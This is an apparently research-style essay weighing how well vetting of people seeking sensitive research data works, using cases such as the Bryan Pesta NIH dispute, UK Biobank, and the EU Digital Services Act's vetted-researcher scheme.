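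Levin also describes results more favourable to vetting. Florida admits some applicants on conditions, mainly because of addiction or mental illness. Of the 44 it admitted this way in 1998 and 1999, ten (23%) later faced discipline, compared with 2.4% in Connecticut. The examiners may have spotted real risks, but Florida also watched these lawyers more closely and punished some of them merely for missing a drug test. Among doctors, supervisors' reports of unprofessional behaviour in medical school were strongly associated with later discipline. Among police officers, gaps and inconsistencies in what they had said about their past when applying also predicted later discipline. References from people who have watched an applicant work, and forms that reviewers check against records, may therefore be more useful than a list of debts. But in a study of hospital trainees, poor conduct was only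 "a weak signal for the rare event of disciplinary action".

The largest study of criminal records, *Does a Criminal Past Predict Worker Performance?* by Lundquist, Pager and Strader, followed 1.3 million people who enlisted in the US armed forces between 2002 and 2009, including some with felony records. According to UMass Amherst, 6.6% of recruits with felony records were discharged for a legal offence, against 5% of the others. Taking 1,000 other recruits in place of 1,000 with felony records would therefore have avoided about 16 such discharges. Recruits with felony records were also 32% more likely to reach the rank of sergeant than similar recruits without a record. These outcomes come from military files, so they do not depend on what soldiers admit. But people with felony records could enlist only after officers had interviewed them and reviewed their offences, references and qualifications.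 The study therefore does not show how people with convictions would behave without this selection.

Studies of credit history in ordinary workplaces found less than Levin did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Credit Screenings Lead to Unfair Hiring* describes research on 178 employees of a financial services company, whose credit reports were unrelated to their performance ratings or to citations for misconduct. A sample that small would probably miss a modest effect on something as rare as misconduct. *An Empirical Investigation of Dispositional Antecedents and Performance-Related Outcomes of Credit Scores* (Bernerth, Taylor and colleagues, 2012) found that credit scores predicted job performance but not whether people broke workplace rules.

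### Integrity tests

Some employers try to measure honesty directly with integrity tests, which are questionnaires designed to predict theft and other harmful behaviour at work. These tests have been studied more than any records check described above. Researchers usually judge them by the correlation between test scores and later behaviour, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if the scores predict behaviour perfectly.

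The most favourable evidence is a 1993 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt. *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* combined 665 correlations, based on 576,460 data points, and found that integrity tests predicted theft, disciplinary problems and absenteeism to a substantial degree. However, the technical report on the same work, *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, found that without employees' self-reports, the tests predicted disruptive behaviour in general better than they predicted theft alone.

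A later meta-analysis by Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, found that the correlation between test scores and misconduct depended heavily on who reported the misconduct. The corrected correlation was 0.42 when employees reported their own, 0.15 when researchers used employers' records, and 0.11 when they relied on other people's reports. For job performance, studies by test publishers found a correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.12 in studies by others. Ones and her co-authors replied in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well* (2012) that the new analysis had used only part of the available data.

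Neither self-reports nor employers' records measure misconduct reliably. People who admit to bad attitudes on a test may just be more willing to admit to bad behaviour in a survey, which would inflate the correlation between test scores and misconduct. Employers' records omit misconduct the employer never noticed, which would usually lower the correlation. The true correlation may well lie between 0.15 and 0.42.

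If the organisation refused the 1,000 worst-scoring of the 10,000 applicants, it would stop about two of the ten misusers with a correlation of 0.15, and five or six with a correlation of 0.42. Refusing 1,000 applicants at random would stop one on average. This rough calculation assumes that test scores and people's tendency to misbehave both follow bell curves, and that the ten misusers have the strongest tendency.

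### When a weak check is still worth using

Defenders of vetting can accept all these figures and still reply that an organisation need not be sure about the people it refuses. If one misuser could do enormous damage and refusing an honest researcher costs little, turning away many honest people to stop one misuser is sensible. Whether it is worth it depends on a comparison:

harm done by one misuser ÷ cost of refusing one honest person > honest people flagged ÷ misusers flagged

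The original check flags 999 honest people and eight misusers, or about 125 honest people for every misuser. If refusing an honest researcher costs $20,000 in lost research, refusing everyone flagged prevents more loss than it causes only when the average misuser would do more than about $2.5 million of damage. Many careless disclosures cause far less damage than that, but the theft of a valuable commercial dataset could easily cause more.

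A check also stops being enough when the potential harm is so great that even the people who pass are too dangerous to admit on the basis of the check alone. The same check passes 8,991 honest people and two misusers, or about 4,500 to one. If turning away an honest researcher costs $20,000, the limit is reached when the average misuser would do about $90 million of damage. Above that, the organisation would do better to admit nobody, or to add other safeguards that reduce the damage an approved person can do. A check is worth acting on only when the ratio of harm to cost lies between the two figures in its row below.

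| Check (10 misusers among 10,000 applicants) | Honest people flagged per misuser flagged | Honest people passed per misuser passed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% sensitivity, 10% false positives | 125 | 4,500 |
| Identity check: 10% sensitivity, 1% false positives | 100 | 1,100 |
| Credit check with Connecticut's error rates | 300 | 1,200 |
| Drawing lots | 999 | 999 |

Debts probably predict serious misuse of data less well than they predict discipline among lawyers. Even if they predicted both equally well, acting on a credit check, at a cost of $20,000 per refusal, would be worthwhile only if the average misuser would do at least about $6 million to $24 million of damage. The risk of catastrophic harm is therefore a poor argument for relying on weak checks, and a better one for restricting what everyone can do, including those who pass.

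These ranges also leave out some costs. Investigating all 10,000 applicants at $1,000 each would cost $10 million, which raises the lower limit for the original check from $2.5 million to about $3.75 million. If half of the misusers it refused found another way in, that limit would then double. The base rate, which nobody knows, matters even more. The check would flag about 12 honest people per misuser if one applicant in 100 were a misuser, and about 1,250 if one in 10,000 were.

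Refusing applicants does the least harm when there are too few places for all of them. The psychologist Paul Sackett notes in *Integrity Testing for Personnel Selection* that employers use integrity tests on the assumption that they have more applicants than openings. They judge a test by whether the workforce as a whole behaves better, not by whether it is right about each person. An employer with 100 applicants for ten jobs must reject 90 of them, so even a weak test improves on chance without adding to the rejections. A data archive has no fixed number of places, and refusing an honest researcher may mean that nobody does the study.

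Rejecting applicants based on a weak predictor of misconduct can also lose an employer more money than it saves. In BioMed Central's *Criminal background and job performance*, researchers estimated that hiring a salesperson with a criminal record added about $43 in expected theft costs but saved about $746 because such employees stayed longer. They called the cost of misconduct highly speculative, but theft costs would have to be about 17 times their estimate to reverse the result.

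An organisation can also respond to a flag with something milder than refusal. The National Research Council advised agencies that insisted on using the polygraph to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. If following up a flag costs $500 instead of $20,000, the original check pays for itself once a misuser would do more than about $62,500 of damage, provided the follow-up can tell the eight misusers from the 999 honest people. If it can't, a data holder could still admit all 1,007 under tighter limits on what they can copy or export, which would burden the honest ones far less than refusal.

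## Applicants who misstate their purpose

Debts and convictions are at best indirect evidence of what someone will do with sensitive data. Committees that review purpose, such as NIH's, ask applicants directly what they plan to do. This works for honest applicants who have misunderstood the limits on a dataset. But if an applicant hides the real aim, the committee reviews a study the applicant doesn't intend to do.

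The best-documented case of this kind is that of Bryan Pesta, the professor who used NIH data on children to write about race and intelligence. He later sued his university, and the lawsuit made emails and testimony public.

### Three requests for one dataset

Pesta had a doctorate in cognitive psychology and taught management at Cleveland State University, which gave him tenure in 2010. He published thirteen papers between 2008 and 2014. Nine of them dealt with intelligence and race, ancestry or some other grouping, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio's *Bryan J. Pesta v. Laura Bloomberg, et al* (2024), the first of two rulings against him.

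In March 2018 Pesta met John Fuerst, a graduate student, to discuss researching race and IQ. They wanted DNA and cognitive test records from a study of about 9,500 young people in the Philadelphia area. NIH releases such records only to tenure-track professors and senior scientists whose institutions back them. Pesta qualified, but Fuerst and two other collaborators, the Danish blogger Emil Kirkegaard and the online writer Jordan Lasker, did not.

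McIntire quotes an email from that month in which Fuerst told Pesta that a focus on gender differences would be "a sneaky way" to get data for studying racial differences. Kirkegaard, writing about other datasets, proposed that the group "mask the nature of the study with usual medical terms". He added that even analyses they never published would be useful, because they could confirm their beliefs in private.

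Pesta then sent NIH three requests for the Philadelphia data, which he testified that he and Fuerst had drafted together.

| Date in 2018 | Purpose given to NIH |
|---|---|
| 12 April | Why men and women differ in brain size but hardly at all in general cognitive ability |
| 15 July | Whether genetic ancestry predicts mental health |
| 19 September | Whether polygenic scores for education and schizophrenia work equally well across ancestry groups, depending on how researchers build them |

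A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. NIH approved all three requests. Pesta later admitted that he never examined the data for the first two questions.

Eight days before the third request, Pesta had asked his university for a paid sabbatical, which it granted. His application said he would study why some people, "and groups of people", are smarter than others, and whether ancestry predicts cognitive ability. In the appeal ruling, *Bryan Pesta v. Cleveland State Univ*, Judge White (2025) contrasts this plain description with what Pesta told NIH.

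Pesta's third request is harder to classify than the first two. He listed intelligence beside educational attainment and proposed to correlate the scores with cognitive ability in White and African American samples separately. He later cited this as proof that he had told NIH about his topic. The university's expert replied that he had proposed to compare methods of building scores, but had then published conclusions about why racial groups differ. Judge White agreed that the request did not disclose the real study. But it contained enough information that an attentive reader at NIH could have asked what he was planning.

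### Publication and investigation

Pesta moved the data outside the locations NIH had approved. He uploaded genetic records to a server in the Netherlands that predicts skin, hair and eye colour. He called the lack of permission an oversight and said that NIH had let other researchers use the same program. He had told the university that he would work on its laptop, but he and Fuerst analysed the records on a computer in his home. According to Pesta, NIH had said that Fuerst, as his research assistant, did not need to apply.

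In *Global Ancestry and Cognitive Ability*, published on 30 August 2019, the four men argued that genes might partly explain the gap in average test scores between Black and White Americans. Pesta had renewed his second request the day before publication without mentioning the paper, which the journal had already accepted. He read the rules as requiring him to report only what was officially published by that date.

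Other researchers complained within weeks. On 19 September NIH told Pesta to stop all work with the Philadelphia data and asked him to explain how he had used them. It announced its findings twenty months later. In the meantime it renewed his third request and then, about a year after ordering him to stop, approved his request for a second set of children's records, from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study. These held brain scans, test results and DNA from more than 11,000 children. NIH did not answer when McIntire asked why it had approved the request.

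In May 2021 NIH found that Pesta had done research outside his second request, shared data with an unapproved service, and failed to report the paper when he renewed. When he appealed, NIH added that Fuerst appeared to hold some of the data and would not destroy them. NIH suspended Pesta's access for three years, and the university dismissed him in February 2022 after its own investigation.

Pesta had published nothing from the second study by then. But he could not tell the university's investigators for certain whether Fuerst had copied data from his home computer, and Fuerst and other ineligible co-authors have kept publishing papers that cite it.

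### The objection to the research and the breach of terms

Pesta denies that he misled NIH. *How to Lose Tenure with One Sentence*, an extract from his book, argues that the dispute was about whether anyone should ask his question at all. He quotes a complaint that called the use of NIH data to study racial differences unethical and a breach of the data agreement, and points out that it did not criticise his methods. Other scientists did, mainly for neglecting explanations other than genes. He also had some evidence of hostility at the university. One member of its investigating committee wanted stronger language calling the research unethical, and the committee never passed his written questions to the witnesses.

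He argued in court that the university had violated the First Amendment by punishing him for his views. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio rejected this claim in October 2024. It noted that the university had known about his work on race and intelligence when it promoted him, and began investigating only after NIH reported serious violations. The court also recorded his admission that he had "screwed up" by not following NIH's requirements. The appeals court upheld the ruling in November 2025. Judge White acknowledged one or two procedural shortcomings, but found that the university would have taken the same action whatever the paper had concluded.

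These rulings are limited evidence that Pesta misstated his purpose, because both courts were deciding whether a university had retaliated against an employee. NIH was not a party, and no trial tested its findings. The phrases about sneaking and masking came from Fuerst and Kirkegaard, not Pesta. But Pesta received Fuerst's suggestion in March, applied in April with a proposal about sex differences, and never carried out that study. An innocent explanation is possible, but it would also have to account for the sabbatical form.

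Uploading the records without permission, giving Fuerst access to data he later refused to destroy, and leaving a paper out of a renewal would have broken the same terms if the paper had been about asthma. So would research outside the approved request, which NIH had already recorded in seven other cases by July 2018. Anyone would probably have been less likely to notice, since an asthma paper would hardly have prompted letters to the university. Pesta may therefore be right that the subject brought scrutiny that other rule-breakers escaped, but he still broke the terms.

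### What vetting could have caught

Pesta's name, job and institutional backing were all genuine, unlike the university affiliation that the researcher in China faked in 2024. Nothing in the court records suggests that fingerprints or a credit report would have raised concern.

Some information available in 2018 did point to the problem. Pesta's university had the sabbatical form, and his publication list showed a long interest in group differences in intelligence. NIH had three requests for the same dataset, made within about five months, each with a different question. Honest researchers often change topics and reuse data, so this would not have justified a refusal, but it would have justified a phone call or a request for the names of everyone who would handle the records. Pesta might not have answered candidly.

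It took publication to expose Pesta, because readers could then see which data the paper used and how. If the group had kept its results private, as Kirkegaard suggested for other datasets, NIH would have had little evidence except Pesta's own reports. When he closed the second request, Pesta reported that he had examined polygenic scores for intelligence, which a more careful rule-breaker would have left out. NIH compared this with the mental health study he had proposed. It based its finding of off-topic research on that report and a second paper about Hispanic Americans, not on *Global Ancestry and Cognitive Ability*.

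NIH has since added a portal where applicants for the second study's data must complete training and pass a knowledge test. This should reduce honest mistakes but will do little to stop people who know the rules and misdescribe their plans.

### Whether refusal kept the group out

The argument for selection assumes that people an organisation turns away cannot get access by another route. That assumption failed at NIH for at least one person, Fuerst, who was not eligible to apply and got the data through someone who was. Pesta maintained that Kirkegaard and Lasker never had the restricted records. Their names on the paper do not prove otherwise, since co-authors often work only from results.

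UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health information on half a million British volunteers, had refused the same circle outright. In October 2024 the Guardian reported that members of a "race science" network had been filmed saying they had its data. Digital Health's *UK Biobank refutes claim that ‘race science’ group accessed data* (2024) says the footage came from the anti-racism group Hope Not Hate, which went undercover in 2023. Hope Not Hate's *Access to UK Biobank* (2024) reports that a writer using the name Simon Wright told Kirkegaard he had downloaded the data and was already working on the IQ results. It also reports that Kirkegaard told an undercover reporter the group got such datasets only when an academic passed them on "under the table".

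UK Biobank rejected the claim. It said it had never approved any of the people named, and had blocked Kirkegaard and his team because they were "not bona fide researchers". A specialist search of the internet and the dark web had found no sign of the data. Wright had mentioned a file type that UK Biobank does not use, so its analysts thought the group most likely had summary results, which anyone can download. UK Biobank added that Kirkegaard had previously claimed to have access while he was still trying to get it, and that the Guardian would not share the full transcript.

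Neither side's evidence is conclusive. People who want to impress a visitor may exaggerate, and the wrong file type counts against Wright's story. But he described a column of seven-digit participant numbers, which one would expect in individual records and not in summary results, though someone familiar with the dataset could have known about that column without having the data. The internet search could have found a copy offered to the public, but not one an academic had given to a friend.

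The route Kirkegaard described was at least possible. Until mid-2024 approved researchers could download much of the data to their own computers, so copies existed outside UK Biobank's control. In 2024 its chief executive was confident that the access procedures were working. Two years later, after sellers in China had advertised participants' records online, an oversight committee reported in UK Biobank (2026) that the organisation had been too slow to police how researchers used the data. In two of the three cases it investigated, people who were not registered on a project had gained access through a registered colleague's account. Nothing connects those cases with Kirkegaard's group, but they show that people without approval could get the data through approved researchers.

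If UK Biobank is right, refusal worked and left the group with only what was already public. If Wright was telling the truth, refusal failed because of an approved researcher whom nobody has identified. Even then, it would have had some effect, because a refused group needs a willing insider, who may be dismissed as Pesta was.

### Why applicants hide their aims

Pesta described his project openly to a university, which had no objection, but in obscure terms to an agency that he and his collaborators expected to refuse. If a committee rejects applications because their purpose is unwelcome, applicants with such purposes have a reason to misstate them.

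The incentive can be written down. Let *h* be the chance that a committee approves an honest description, and *d* the chance that it approves a disguised one. Access is worth *V* to the applicant, who has a chance *q* of being caught later and would then lose *L*. Honesty is worth *hV*, and disguise is worth *d*(*V* − *qL*). For an applicant without scruples, disguise pays when

*qL* ÷ *V* < 1 − *h* ÷ *d*

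Suppose that disguised requests succeed 78% of the time, NIH's usual approval rate. If an honest description has a 70% chance of approval, an expected penalty (*qL*) of just over 10% of the value of access is enough to make honesty the better choice. If the honest description has only a 10% chance, the expected penalty must exceed 87% of that value. A committee that is stricter about topics therefore has to be better at catching liars. The chance of being caught (*q*) may be close to zero for analyses that nobody publishes.

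Researchers with no interest in race also complain about NIH's judgments. In City Journal's *Don’t Even Go There*, James Lee writes that NIH refused him and his colleagues access to some data on intelligence and education because it considered the research "stigmatizing", and in other cases withdrew access it had already granted. He says none of the studies concerned race or sex differences. Lee argues that NIH should protect participants' privacy and safety and otherwise let scientists choose their questions. This is one side's account, but if it is accurate, NIH denied some applicants access because they were honest about their purpose.

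Hope Not Hate criticised UK Biobank for approving a company whose founder also created a service that predicts the IQ of embryos. UK Biobank replied that embryo screening in the US was entirely consistent with its conditions.

Standards can also change with the government. In *Open Science, Counterscience, and the Limits of Trust*, the bioethicist Sabrina Derrington accepts that NIH's safeguards failed in Pesta's case, but warns that any system that judges whether a research question is appropriate is open to bias and political change. McIntire reports that within weeks of President Trump's return to office in 2025, NIH removed skin color, ancestry and ethnicity from its description of stigmatizing research for one large database.

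### What a written purpose is good for

The case for judging purposes anyway starts with participants' consent. Several families in the second study told McIntire that they would never have taken part if they had known how people might use the data. Other safeguards do not prevent uses that participants object to. A secure research environment might have blocked the upload to the Netherlands and kept the records off Pesta's home computer. But he could have run the same analysis inside it and exported the same averages, because reviewers there mainly look for results that could identify someone.

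A written purpose also gives investigators something to compare the finished work with, even when the applicant has deceived the committee. NIH only had to show that Pesta had proposed a study of mental health and reported one of intelligence. It did not have to prove what he was thinking in 2018 or decide whether research on race and intelligence is legitimate. Without the written proposal, the case against him would have rested on the upload, the unreported paper and Fuerst's copy.

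A mismatch between a paper and the request is easier to show when the request is specific. The second request was specific enough to make the mismatch plain, but it took an expert on statistical methods to explain why the paper fell outside the third. The university's own research integrity officer seemed to accept in testimony that Pesta could have done the research under the third request. An applicant who writes vaguely therefore gives the committee less to refuse and investigators less to enforce later.

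A data holder could keep much of this benefit and reduce the incentive to lie by requiring a precise purpose and a list of everyone involved, but refusing only projects that the participants' consent or the law rules out. Applicants with unpopular but permitted questions could then be honest without being refused for it. However, the data holder would have to approve some research that participants dislike, unless the consent forms clearly excluded it.

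Someone also has to compare the research with the stated purpose. *It's Time to Safeguard Genomic Data*, a Petrie-Flom Center article by Lauren Hammer Breslow and Vanessa Smith responding to the Pesta revelations, calls for every applicant to state a clear and ethically appropriate aim. It also calls for audits and limits on copying, because it assumes that some applicants will act in bad faith. UK Biobank checks each project's annual report against the original application, although researchers write those reports themselves. A draft NIH policy (2025) sets four minimum standards for outside repositories that hold data from NIH-funded research: advance review of requests, identity checks, restrictions on countries of concern, and data security. It does not require those repositories to check whether researchers did the study they proposed.

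## Whether an institution's backing restrains its researchers

NIH required Bryan Pesta's university to back his requests before it would consider them, and many other data holders set the same condition. They cannot watch every researcher, so they prefer applicants whose employer will vouch for them, supervise the work and take responsibility if something goes wrong.

That reasoning contains three claims: the applicant belongs to the institution, the institution oversees what the applicant does with the data, and the institution has something to lose if the applicant misuses them. A university cannot oversee someone it doesn't know about, and it has little reason to oversee anyone if it has nothing to lose.

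### Whether the affiliation is real

In 2024, a researcher in China obtained American children's data by falsely claiming a university's backing. The claim got the researcher past NIH's ban on access by countries of concern. McIntire explains that these countries could use the data for blackmail, recruiting spies or military purposes. NIH made the strong claim to McIntire that it had since "made enhancements that will prevent this type of incident".

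According to ABCD Study's *What happened that led to the New York Times article of 1/24/2026?*, researchers must now belong to an approved institution and have no history of data misuse or scientific misconduct, in addition to completing NIH's training. A list of approved institutions keeps out people who invent an employer, but people can still falsely claim to work for a listed institution unless somebody confirms the claim with that employer.

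Affiliation checks can also turn away honest applicants. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe applying for TikTok data under a new EU scheme. They worked full time at Dutch universities but failed to prove it because their documents were in a language that the deciding authority, in Ireland, does not accept. A translation would fix that. Still, this authority rejected a real affiliation and another agency accepted a fake one, even though affiliation ought to be among the easiest facts about an applicant to establish.

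### Whether the employer oversees the work

On paper, institutions share responsibility for how their researchers use sensitive data. The NIMH Data Archive, which holds mental health research data for NIH, has a user agreement that makes both the institution and the researcher responsible for appropriate use. The institution must have policies to ensure that researchers close out their access before they move elsewhere, and the archive ends the access of anyone who changes employer. The HBCD Study, an NIH study of young children, tells families that researchers and their employers both sign a contract.

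But an official can sign such a contract without ever seeing the analysis, which in Pesta's case took place on his home computer.

An academic can also do the work outside the university, as happened in the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, collected Facebook data with a quiz app that he ran through his own company, Global Science Research. The app gathered data about its users and their friends, up to 87 million people by Facebook's later estimate. In Shen and Vilhuber's view, the original collection was within Facebook's terms, and the breach was the later transfer of the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The Guardian later reported that a university ethics panel had turned down Kogan's 2015 proposal to use Facebook data for academic research, but the panel had no authority over his company. Facebook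 had not relied on the university either, because any app developer could collect such data at the time. The case is therefore weak evidence about how well affiliation checks work, but it does show that an employer may never review much of what an academic does.

Another Facebook dataset from the same university leaked after a lecturer shared a login with students. An app called myPersonality had collected personality test results and profile data, and its makers shared records on about three million users with other academics. New Scientist reported in May 2018 that more than 280 people at nearly 150 institutions had registered for access. The lecturer gave students the login for a course project, and it was then available on a public code-sharing site for about four years. The University of Cambridge said that the app's creator had built it before joining the university, and that it had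 not gone through the university's ethics approval. The students' own institution could have supervised their use of the data only if it had known they had it.

Oversight can also miss the problem. In 2008 Harvard researchers released the Facebook profiles of an entire class of students, without names, after getting permission from Facebook and approval from a university ethics board. Within days the media scholar Michael Zimmer worked out which college the students attended, mainly from the published description of the data, which made it much easier to recognise students with unusual combinations of nationality and subject. The researchers and the board had underestimated how much the description revealed. Since the researchers had not deceived anyone, a specialist in disclosure risk would probably have helped them more than a closer check on their credentials.

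Platforms have far more control over their employees than a university has over its professors, since they choose their staff, assign their work and run the computers they use, yet employees have still misused user data. In December 2022 ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, admitted that employees had obtained journalists' user data while trying to find out who was leaking to the press. It dismissed four people. Some of those involved worked in internal audit, which investigates staff misconduct. In August 2022 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he took money and a luxury watch in return for information about the kingdom's critics. They accused a second employee, who had left for Saudi Arabia, of looking up more than 6,000 accounts.

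These cases suggest that a real job and a watchful employer are not enough to prevent misuse. They don't show that employees behave worse than academics, because platform staff handle user data every day and can often see much more of it than an outside researcher would, so they have more opportunities to misuse it. The ByteDance employees were trying to solve a problem for the company, and an employer restrains its staff most reliably when it disapproves of what they are doing. Universities generally approve of new datasets and publications.

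### What the employer has to lose

Even an employer that dislikes misuse has to decide how much to spend on preventing it. Suppose *p* is the chance that a project leads to misuse, *r* the share of that misuse which supervision would prevent, *q* the chance that anyone discovers it, and *L* what the employer then loses. On financial grounds alone, supervision is worth its cost when

cost of supervising one project < *p* × *r* × *q* × *L*

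A rough estimate of what supervision is worth to a university can start from one misuse per 1,000 projects, which is close to NIH's recorded rate of violations per approval. The other figures here are invented. If supervision would prevent half of this misuse, one misuse in ten comes to light, and each discovery costs the university $1 million, then supervision is worth $50 per project to the university. That would hardly pay for an hour of a security officer's time. The result doesn't depend much on the exact figures, because when misuse is rare and seldom discovered, even a large loss gives the employer little reason to look closely at any one project.

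A data holder can raise *L* by suspending a whole institution when one researcher breaks the rules, as UK Biobank has done. If that cost the university $20 million, supervision would be worth $1,000 per project, and colleagues who might lose their own access would have a reason to speak up. But harsher penalties also give the employer, which is often in the best position to discover misuse, more reason to keep quiet. A penalty that doubled *L* but halved *q* would achieve nothing. A data holder can reduce this problem by being more lenient with institutions that report themselves, or by auditing projects itself so that discovery does not depend on the employer.

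The researcher has usually had more to lose than the institution. McIntire reports that Pesta's three-year suspension was the most severe penalty NIH had ever issued. It did not apply to his employer, Cleveland State University. The university still dismissed him, so an employer may act even when it does not face suspension itself. But the dismissal came after the misuse, and it does not show that fear of embarrassment had made the university supervise him better.

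### The EU's vetted-researcher scheme

The EU's new scheme for platform data requires more of institutions than Facebook or NIH did. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, entitles vetted researchers to non-public data from the largest platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million users in the EU. There are about 25 of these services, recently including ChatGPT. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as illegal content or harm to elections. The European Commission adopted detailed rules for the procedure, called a delegated act, in July 2025, and applications opened that October.

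An applicant for data access under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) must meet seven conditions. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* reproduces the article, and *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, from the Croatian regulator HAKOM, summarises several of the conditions. Goanta and Iamnitchi's team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar, wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election, but failed five of the seven conditions.

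| Condition | Result for Goanta and Iamnitchi's team |
|---|---|
| Affiliation with a research organisation | Failed: documents in the wrong language |
| Independence from commercial interests | Failed: too little detail |
| Disclosure of funding | Not among the failures they list |
| Ability to keep the data secure and confidential | Failed: insufficient proof |
| Need for the particular data and time periods | Failed: too little justification |
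| Research on systemic risks or their reduction | Not among the failures they list |
| Commitment to publish the results | Failed: unclear what they would publish, given data protection |

The regulator in the country where a platform has its EU base decides on applications. For most platforms this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, whose *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) puts its share at 15 of the 25 designated services. Researchers may apply to it directly or go first to the regulator in their own country, whose opinion does not bind the Irish one. In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, Coimisiún na Meán encourages applicants based in the EU to go first to their own regulator because it expects so many applications. The regulators have 80 working days to check an application and draw up a formal request to the platform, according to Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver*. The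 platform can ask for changes to the request if it does not have the data or if sharing them would endanger its security or trade secrets, but it does not choose the researchers.

Approval covers one project, so a vetted researcher must apply again to study something else. The regulator must grant vetted status to anyone who shows that they meet seven conditions, none of which covers the applicant's past conduct. A researcher with a history of data misuse could apparently still qualify, whereas the ABCD Study's new rules would exclude them. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* questions whether regulators have enough means to reject problematic applications. The Irish regulator can at least demand further information before deciding, under the Law Reform Commission's text of the *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009).

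*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises the heavier security requirements in notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Applicants need a data management plan, an assessment of the risks to the people the data describe, and security that follows ISO 27001 and 27002, two international standards for protecting information. The delegated act also lets the regulator require researchers to work in a secure research environment when the data are sensitive enough.

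Few academics can meet these requirements alone. Goanta and Iamnitchi found that the kind of security plan they had used to satisfy research funders was not enough. They now describe the process as "an institutional application with a researcher’s face", and advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. When a team spans several universities, they may need contracts that settle who is liable if the data leak. The scheme therefore makes it hard for a university to sign without examining the project, as it could in the past. A university that has negotiated its share of the liability at least knows that the project exists and where the data will be.

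Some of these requirements would have hindered Kogan, because his company could not have applied as a research organisation independent of commercial interests. But an academic who applied through the university could still have passed the data to a company afterwards, unless the regulator had let them use it only in a secure environment.

Whether the employer stays interested in the project depends on what happens after approval. A law firm's article on Mondaq describes an "unusual need for ongoing oversight" by the Irish regulator, which can end access if a researcher no longer meets the conditions. That would stop the project but might do the university little other harm. EU data protection law allows much larger penalties, but each member state decides whether public bodies, including many universities, can be fined. Researchers outside Europe may also apply, according to the Weizenbaum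 Institute's guide to the scheme, and a European regulator would find it harder to penalise their employers.

### Results so far

The scheme has no record of misuse to examine because it had apparently given nobody data by mid-September 2026. The European Commission (2026) reported in *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May. It described them as under assessment and gave no figure for refusals, though Goanta and Iamnitchi had been refused in February. The next day, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that no researcher had obtained access, but that an EU official thought regulators were getting closer to granting it. Bruns noted in mid-September, almost eleven months after the scheme opened, that regulators had still not approved anyone.

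Because no applications have been approved, the lack of known misuse is not evidence that the vetting works. The delays don't prove that it is too strict either, since regulators and applicants are both learning a new procedure, and Goanta and Iamnitchi applied on the first day, before much of the guidance existed. They blame themselves for part of the result and defend a high burden of proof for data this sensitive. Platforms went further while the EU was drafting the rules, arguing, according to Bruns, that researchers would handle the data negligently and should be accountable for it. Bruns also records Weller's reply that the same companies regularly sell such data to customers. Careless handling by those customers would harm users just as much.

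Under Article 40's second route, which covers data already public on a platform, the platforms decide who gets access. Bruns reports in other conference notes that X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. The two companies may attract different applicants, but a gap that wide suggests the outcome depends heavily on who does the vetting. X also has a record of obstruction, and the Commission has fined it in proceedings that covered its duty to provide public data for research.

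NIH's figures cannot show whether an institution's backing restrains researchers, because every approved NIH user has that backing and there is no group without it for comparison. The public-data route is open to researchers from non-profit groups as well as universities. If platforms or regulators audited both groups in the same way, they could see whether university researchers follow the rules more closely. The two groups might still differ in training, money and choice of topic, and good behaviour with public posts may not carry over to private messages.

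The comparison would also need many more people than the EU scheme has attracted. If 1 in 1,000 university researchers and 2 in 1,000 other researchers misused the data, auditors would need to examine about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could get an answer sooner by counting smaller breaches, such as failing to delete data on time or letting an unlisted colleague log in. If 5% of one group and 10% of the other did such things, about 430 people in each would be enough.

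## People who turn to misuse after approval

A university can confirm that a researcher works there, and an investigator can examine the researcher's past, but neither can establish what the researcher will want in five years. The argument for vetting therefore assumes that people stay much as they were when an organisation checked them. Intelligence and defence agencies offer the hardest test of that assumption, because they vet people more thoroughly than any data archive does and have studied many of those who betrayed them anyway.

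Unlike typical researchers, many of the people in these studies handled secrets daily for years, and foreign governments would pay for what they knew. The studies are therefore better evidence about theft and espionage than about carelessness or unapproved research.

### What a security clearance covers

In the United States, people need a clearance to see classified information, and the highest level is Top Secret. Applicants fill in a long questionnaire about their relatives, foreign contacts, jobs, debts and offences. Investigators compare the answers with police, court and credit records, and for Top Secret they also interview people who know the applicant.

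An official then judges the file against 13 guidelines. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) breaks these down into 75 grounds for concern, including foreign ties, debt, drug use, heavy drinking, mental health, crime and past mishandling of protected information. To see protected information, a person with a clearance must also sign a binding promise of secrecy and need the particular information for their work (Herbig, 2017, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*).

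### Insiders who joined in good faith

The most quoted figure on this question comes from the UK government's Insider Data Collection Study, carried out by the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), which then advised British organisations on security. The study's main findings appeared in 2013 and drew on more than 120 cases. CPNI's *Reducing Insider Risk* describes the study as a review of insider acts from the UK and overseas, to learn how and why they happened and what could have prevented them. The document defines an insider as someone who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes, which covers leaks, theft and the corruption of internal procedures as well as spying.

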